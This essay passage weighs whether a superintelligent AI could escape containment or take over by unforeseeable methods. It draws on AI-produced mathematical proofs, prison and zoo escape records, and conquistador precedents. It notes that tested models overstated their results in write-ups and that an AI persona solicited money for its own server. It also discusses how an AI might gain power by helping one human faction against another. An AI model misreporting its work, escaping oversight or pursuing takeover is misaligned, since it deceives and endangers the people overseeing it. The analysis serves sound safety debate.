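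Both assumptions turned out to be false. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. They could hardly have done this without understanding the proof, so this too was an unlisted method. Vassilevska Williams had also co-written the February paper, so the AI had found something that a leading expert on the problem had not.

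The practical gain is tiny. The new 3SUM exponent saves a factor of *n*^0.0008, which is about 1% for lists of a million numbers. Halving the work would require lists of roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers each, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI can therefore disprove a limit that experts had relied on and still gain no useful new power.

AI systems have also proved limits, including one on how fast two *n* × *n* grids of numbers, known as matrices, can be multiplied. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps, and since the late 1960s researchers have found methods with lower and lower exponents. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. In November, an OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4. The exponent surprised Aaronson, but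 he was even more surprised that the model could prove any limit above 2, because he had not expected this to be much easier than some of the hardest problems in his field.

The experts who expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2 had overestimated what an algorithm could do. No superintelligence will find a method with an exponent below 9/4. An AI that can find unlisted methods can therefore sometimes also prove that no more exist.

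The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was also about a limit. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed that if a sufficiently simple function depends on many yes-or-no inputs, at least one input must noticeably affect the result. In their precise version, the function is a polynomial of degree *d*, and that input's effect is at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*.

They had already shown that this would limit quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can look for the bit of input that affects this probability most, read it, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. If there is always a bit with a large enough effect, a quantum computer can't be exponentially faster than an ordinary one at yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

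PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced on 6 November that the start-up's research system had found a proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The result was no surprise, because it rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most researchers never believed in, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). But a proof had been hard to find. Some specialists had built whole research programmes around the conjecture, and two mathematicians withdrew an attempted proof in 2019 after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw, as Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

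Experts were soon able to follow the new proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues explain it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), dated one day after the announcement. They had seen the proof earlier and used Anthropic's public models to help them. They organise the proof into four main steps and connect each to earlier research. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. In this case, the AI seems to have found a proof within human reach sooner than people would have.

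### Seventeen million lines

The best candidate for an unrecognisable method is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

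Most number theorists believed the hypothesis but had no idea how to prove it. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version, and even that astonished some of them. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no accompanying paper because, Alpöge explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take nearly 24 years.

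Mathematicians were nevertheless sure within a day that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers established four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. What the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept every step.

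In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports that he ran further checks on his university's computers and also found no errors.

Without a proof checker, these mathematicians would have been much like the householder with the sketch of an air conditioner. They would have had a complete and accurate plan but no way to tell in a reasonable time that it worked. The checker let them confirm that it worked before anyone could fully explain why. The proof is the clearest case so far of a method that people could recognise only with a machine's help.

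People may still come to understand the proof. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so many of the ideas are familiar. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that is meant to explain the proof in classical terms. The guide is unfinished, and the main inequality still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove.

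A version of the proof posted on 25 November has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The same reader could finish it in about five working weeks, although a line of a compressed proof may take longer to follow. The original length was therefore a poor guide to how complicated the proof had to be.

Aaronson expects that it could take years to understand the solutions AI is now producing. Human proofs can also take years to understand. Experts needed about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains ideas that no person could grasp.

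### How often AI succeeds

These cases are famous partly because the AI succeeded. To avoid this selection bias, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) starts with a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

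Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count a similar share in the October release, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%. These shares don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes come from trying a great many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

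A count of solved problems leaves out most of the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, who tested AI models on open problems, quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI did say how many open problems it had given its model in October. Leech and colleagues report that the number was about 4,000, so the 372 results amount to a success rate of about 9%. By OpenAI's count, only 63% of those results were full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

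In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, with up to $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test was unusually hard, because the researchers picked problems partly for their difficulty and AI had already solved some of his other problems. Newer models might do better.

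These results strongly support the claim that a better searcher will find methods that people have missed. They give much less support to the claim that it will find one for any particular goal, since the models failed on most of the problems that people gave them. A prediction in October that OpenAI's model would solve some famous problems would have been clearly right, but a prediction that it would solve one problem picked at random from the 4,000 would probably have been wrong.

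### Finding a method and checking it

The Jacobian counterexample shows how much harder it can be to find a result than to check it. Mathematicians had been looking for an answer for 87 years, but a patient student can check the map in an afternoon. Human proofs can have the same gap. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that Hao Huang's 2019 proof of that well-known conjecture had been hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to understand completely.

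A plan for acting in the world is usually much harder to check than a proof. The proof checker Lean can check a proof only because mathematics has exact rules and everything relevant to the proof is in the file. No comparable program can check a plan to reform a tax system, because nobody can write down all the facts about how people will react. The planner would have to rely on judgement or experiment, and an experiment may have irreversible consequences.

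Exact rules and quick checks also help an AI find methods, because it can discard a wrong step immediately. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on a task without this advantage. The models had to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated what they had done in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

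Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample, which had eluded mathematicians for decades, but failed to match recent work by AI researchers. One possible reason is that training experiments are slow and their results are noisy, so the model gets less feedback for its effort. This single test with one target doesn't rule out AI inventing training methods, but it does show that a system's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere.

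A mathematical problem stays the same while an AI works on it, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. An AI in a conflict with people would face opponents who could respond to what it did, and it might not get a second attempt.

Mathematicians also need no laboratory or factory to finish a proof, so they are hardly limited by the time and materials that constrain other projects. Turning a theorem into something useful usually takes much more work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. Algorithms are a partial exception, because anyone with a computer can use one as soon as they have it. Aaronson expects some future algorithms to break encryption that people rely on today.

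Finally, these AI systems were doing what their makers wanted. The surprises were in the methods, or in which answer turned out to be true, but the goal was always to settle a question that people had asked. That goal was also unusually easy to state exactly. Experts had agreed on a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released the proof, so the volunteers could confirm that Claude had proved the right statement. Even in mathematics, stating the goal correctly takes care. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

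## Real captives and conquests

The records of prisons, zoos and wars are the closest real parallel to the stories about a clever prisoner because, unlike mathematical problems, they involve guards or armies trying to stop an opponent.

### Prisoners who stay inside

HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026. The prisons held 87,342 people at the end of that month, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026), so about one prisoner in 6,200 escaped. All 14 got away from staff escorting them outside, so nobody broke out of a prison. Only four were still free 30 days later. Private contractors made 589,420 escort journeys that year, and 11 prisoners escaped from them, or one in every 54,000 journeys.

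Many prisoners have years to think and a strong wish to leave, and some are surely cleverer than their guards. The official figures don't record intelligence, but if being a little cleverer were enough to escape, more prisoners would do it.

Prisons have also become harder to escape from. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) lists 131 escapes from prisons and escorts in 1996–97 and 12 in 2024–25, although prisons now hold many more people. Prisoners can hardly have become less intelligent in that time, so the most likely explanation is that the prison service learned from earlier escapes, something the five-year-old guards in the stories never do.

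HMPPS counted 192 releases in error, nearly 14 times the number of escapes. These can happen when someone misplaces a warrant or miscalculates a sentence, and by definition the prisoner has not deliberately contributed to the mistake. The service sometimes takes a long time to notice these mistakes, and it added 54 late-recorded cases to the previous year's total. An AI's makers could make similar mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did when they connected models to the internet while telling them that they were in a simulation.

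Prisons are also much better at keeping people in than at keeping contraband out. Staff found mobile phones 11,916 times and drugs 26,630 times during the year. An AI would mostly need to exchange information with people outside, and information is easier to move than a phone, so the low escape rate may make containing an AI look easier than it would be.

The figures also leave out the case that matters most to the argument, because no prison has ever held anyone as far above the guards in intelligence as a superintelligence would be above humans. Prisoners and guards have roughly the same range of ability, and the guards have the walls, the keys and the help of the police. The low escape rate shows only that a small advantage in intelligence does little against those defenses.

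### Orangutans who got out

Zoo animals are less intelligent than their keepers, but they sometimes escape anyway. In 1968, staff at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, kept finding an orangutan called Fu Manchu and his companions outside their enclosure. The head keeper assumed that someone was leaving a door unlocked and threatened to fire whoever it was. Then the staff saw Fu Manchu pull a door away from its frame and slip the latch with a piece of wire. The journalist Eugene Linden, who tells the story in *The Parrot's Lament* (1999), reports that the orangutan had been hiding the wire in his mouth.

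Ken Allen, an orangutan at San Diego Zoo, climbed out of his enclosure three times in the summer of 1985 and wandered around looking at the other animals. Keepers dressed as visitors to try to catch him escaping. The zoo eventually hired rock climbers to find every handhold he might be using, then removed the handholds.

The keepers in Omaha knew that a wire can open a latch. They overlooked the method because they had a more obvious explanation and a whole zoo to look after, while Fu Manchu could study one door all day. Ken Allen had a physical advantage, since an orangutan can climb walls that most people cannot. A captive with time, attention and a suitable body can therefore find a method its keepers did not foresee, without being more intelligent than they are.

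This partly supports the argument, because a cleverer captive with as much free time would presumably find more ways out. But once the keepers knew what the orangutans were doing, they could take away the wire and the handholds. Both animals are famous only because they escaped, and most orangutans in zoos never do.

### Lions and nuclear weapons

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) compares whole species instead of individual captives. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos and have brought them close to extinction. Alexander considers intelligence our only advantage over them. He suggests that a superintelligence might find a pattern of sounds that puts anyone who hears it into a hypnotic state. He admits this sounds silly to him, but says nuclear weapons would probably have sounded silly to lions wondering what people could do.

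A nuclear weapon is a good example of an unrecognisable method, because no lion could have understood one even with the plans in front of it. But people defeated lions with spears, guns, poison and farms, not nuclear weapons. Lions couldn't foresee most of these methods either, but foresight would hardly have helped, because a lion that understood rifles would still have had no way to stop people from making them.

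Much of the harm people do to other animals involves no plan against them. A reader of Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that side effects of human activity endanger more than half of all primate species. People cut down forests for timber and farmland, and the monkeys lose their homes. A powerful enough AI could harm people in the same way, without needing to surprise them.

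Alexander also considers an imaginary reader's objection that lions would tear apart a single person with no materials for building technology. He doesn't dispute this, but answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation around it to manipulate. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI in a data centre dropped into 10,000 BC might have difficulty manipulating the world. In both answers, the outcome depends on the mind's surroundings as well as the mind itself.

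### What separates people from chimpanzees

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, finds that cleverer animals don't generally control less clever ones, as they would if intelligence alone decided which species dominates. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't remake the forest to suit themselves. The post, whose writer doesn't claim to be an expert, concludes that people differ from other animals in some more particular way, and that nobody has shown that a similar divide must separate us from a more intelligent AI.

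Several readers thought the difference was accumulated culture. One summarised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that people became powerful by copying one another and adding small improvements over many generations. Henrich describes European explorers who died because they didn't know how to find or prepare the food in places where local people lived comfortably. He also describes isolated groups that became too small to preserve their skills and forgot how to make complex things such as boats.

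The timing fits this account. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Another reader quoted the writer David Chapman, who argues that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and that their later rise in power didn't come from greater innate intelligence. He probably goes too far, since early people already had fire and spears. But if people had brains much like ours for so long before anyone built a city, a better brain doesn't quickly produce power by itself.

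Supporters of the argument reply, with good reason, that an AI would not have to start from nothing, because it learns from human writing. It could also copy what it learns to other machines in minutes, while people take 20 or 30 years to train an expert. One reader suggested imagining that you wake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal. After a few of your days, you could no longer keep up.

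The reply removes one obstacle but doesn't show how far ahead the AI would get. People gained a great advantage over chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge, which chimpanzees barely do, whereas an AI would accumulate knowledge faster than people, who already do so. As the post's writer notes in the discussion, we don't know whether the second difference would matter as much as the first. The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle this, because only one species has ever gone from barely accumulating knowledge to accumulating a great deal of it.

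### A cat and some emus

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski collected cases in which the less intelligent side wins. In a 2016 talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking was almost completely paralysed, and he could not have persuaded the cat to get in even after studying it for years. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it would have no body and would have to persuade people to do things. Even Einstein, who could have picked the cat up, would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted him quite well.

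Hawking would have asked someone else to do it, since he could talk to people even though he couldn't talk to the cat. An AI could also ask people for help. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked for money to rent its own server. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. After other people donated a cryptocurrency that it then promoted, its holdings were worth about $51 million on paper. Truth Terminal got people to act for it by asking for money, which is an old method rather than an unforeseen one.

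The cat also doesn't understand threats or promises, so it can't give in to them, an advantage that Cegłowski doesn't discuss. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a related point about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly can't swerve, the other does best by giving way, however clever they are. Being unable to respond to an argument can protect the weaker side, but only when the stronger side wants to avoid a crash.

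Cegłowski's other example is Australia's "Emu War". He says that in the 1930s motorised army units tried to massacre emus to help farmers, and that the birds won by scattering and avoiding pitched battles. He tells the story as a joke, and the army's effort was much smaller than he suggests. In 1932, a major and two soldiers went to Western Australia with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. They killed perhaps a thousand of roughly 20,000 birds before the government ended the campaign.

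Three men with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in a few weeks. Two years later, the state had much more success by paying a large number of hunters, who collected bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months. Farmers also put up fences. Greater intelligence had not guaranteed people a quick victory, but it had left them with other methods to try. An AI that failed once might also be able to try again, unless people noticed the first attempt and switched it off.

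### Cortés and Pizarro

Unlike the emus, the opponents of the Spanish conquistadors could recruit allies and learn about their enemy's weapons. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a small force can take over a much larger one without an enormous advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In 1520, he left some of his men there while he defeated a second Spanish force that had come to arrest him. When he returned, the city rose against him and drove him out with heavy losses. He took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and went back the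 next year with a much larger army, which took the city that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor, Atahualpa, at a meeting, ruled through him for some months and then killed him. The Spanish took another 40 years to gain complete control. Kokotajlo's third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

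Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned from earlier expeditions. He thinks an AI might not need unimaginable weapons either, much as Karnofsky argues that very large numbers of ordinary AIs could be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same conquest to make almost the opposite point. The chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on how an AI would win opens with an Aztec warrior watching the first Spanish ship approach and wondering whether the strangers might "point a long stick at us, and we fall over dead." His friend, who has never seen a gun, finds the idea ridiculous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to attack with technology that we didn't think was possible, which they say would "be like the Aztecs facing down guns."

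### Guns, disease and allies

The parable fairly illustrates how a real weapon can sound like fantasy to people who have never seen one, but it is misleading as an account of why the Aztecs lost. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes Spanish guns as so slow to reload that the soldiers mostly fought with swords. Before he read detailed histories, he had guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that guns would matter less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, though he gave the exact ranking only a 20% chance of being right.

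The guns also didn't stay a surprise for long. Cortés fired a cannon in front of Moctezuma's envoys in 1519, more than two years before Tenochtitlán fell. The city's defenders lost even though they had learned a good deal about how the Spanish fought. By the final siege, they were fixing captured Spanish swords to long poles and driving stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish boats.

Some historians do think technology was decisive. In an article reprinted on the website Hall of Maat, Camilla Townsend argues that the Spaniards' technological advantage was large enough to ensure their victory, especially if we count more than guns as technology. Her argument fits Kokotajlo's account better than it fits the parable, because the Aztecs already fought with obsidian blades and could see at once what a sharper and stronger steel sword would do.

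Many others put more weight on disease. A reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, had destroyed American societies before the conquerors arrived. This is a strong explanation for Peru, where an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and left two of his sons fighting over the throne. It is weaker for Mexico, where smallpox arrived in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital and seized its ruler. Smallpox then killed the next emperor and much of the city's population before the final siege.

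Kokotajlo at first accepted that his argument might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that concession after reading what he called three giant history books, and he points out that no plague helped Afonso. Afonso is a useful comparison, but he captured ports, a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

Smallpox is also a poor example of a clever method. Cortés didn't plan the epidemic, nobody in Europe knew what caused the disease, and neither side could have foreseen it. The weaker side can therefore suffer a disaster it could never have predicted, even when the stronger side is no better at finding methods.

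Allies mattered at least as much. The science journalist Lizzie Wade describes the conquest as a war between the Mexica, the people who ruled the Aztec empire, and the Tlaxcalans "that some Europeans were also there for." The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), rejects the idea that a few exceptional men did it alone, and emphasises disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. Textbooks, however, have often described a tiny group defeating an empire. The American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say* reproduces one from 2000 that credits the conquest to Cortés and "a small band of men".

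Kokotajlo's own figures support them. He estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. About one in 80 to one in 200 of the attackers was Spanish, and the two armies may have been roughly the same size. Leela wins chess games with about five-sixths of its opponent's material. Cortés seems to have overcome a far greater handicap only if we don't count his native allies.

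Cortés's success still needs explaining, because the Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations without taking Tenochtitlán, and the Spanish eventually ruled both. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a series of steps in which each victory attracts allies for the next battle. An AI could do the same by helping one group of people against another. But rulers have always known that their enemies might unite with a newcomer, so the Aztecs already knew of this method.

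### Unforeseeable or only unfamiliar

The kidnappings look more like a method the victims could not have foreseen. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk cites Jared Diamond's argument, in *Guns, Germs and Steel*, that the conquerors succeeded largely by doing things outside the local culture's frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to talk and then seizing him. The reader calls this a weak form of cognitive uncontainability, in Arbital's sense of the term.

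Another reader replied that the Incas understood deception. Spanish accounts report Atahualpa saying afterwards that he had intended to capture Pizarro. If that is true, he had thought of the method and expected to use it first. The evidence is not very reliable, because the Spanish had reasons to make the ambush look like self-defence. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors' writings presented their conquest as a just war. The story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god has a similar weakness, since it comes from a Spanish writer who relied on interviews held decades later.

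The Spanish had much more experience of such meetings. Restall describes seizing the local ruler as a routine practice they had developed in the Caribbean, and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico. Atahualpa was meeting Europeans for the first time. He had about 80,000 soldiers nearby and good reason to think that 168 strangers would not dare attack him. He misjudged what they would risk. But an adviser who had seen Mexico could have warned him in one sentence, and he would have understood.

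The kidnapping was therefore unfamiliar to Atahualpa, but he could have understood it. At most, he had not thought of the method, and he may only have failed to predict that the Spanish would use it. His mistake is still a serious warning for planners, because a method they would have understood can defeat them if nobody mentions it in time. People facing a superintelligence might be even worse off, since nobody would have met one before.

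None of these conquests involved a difference in intelligence, since the Spanish, the Aztecs and the Incas had the same kind of brain. They differed in experience, equipment and resistance to disease. Another example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a military adviser in 1825 faces an army from 2025, also involves no difference in intelligence. The adviser would lose for lack of later inventions, like the householder who couldn't make sense of the air conditioner.

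### Cases chosen after the event

Writers usually choose historical examples because they already know how the events ended. Alexander, for instance, treats Satoshi Nakamoto as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer could do online. Nakamoto published the design for Bitcoin on the internet and became a billionaire on paper. Nakamoto's success shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often a clever idea works, because millions of people have posted ideas online without becoming rich.

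Kokotajlo anticipates this complaint. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a third conqueror from the same period, and he found Afonso. This makes coincidence less likely, but someone who searches for successful conquerors will mostly find successful ones. When a listener asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said the same nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

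A better test would start with every expedition that set out, as HMPPS starts with every escort journey, and record how each one ended. It would include the 1528 expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520. Narváez landed in Florida with the same kinds of weapons and horses as Cortés and marched inland with about 300 men. They found no empire to conquer and no allies, and four of them eventually reached Mexico.
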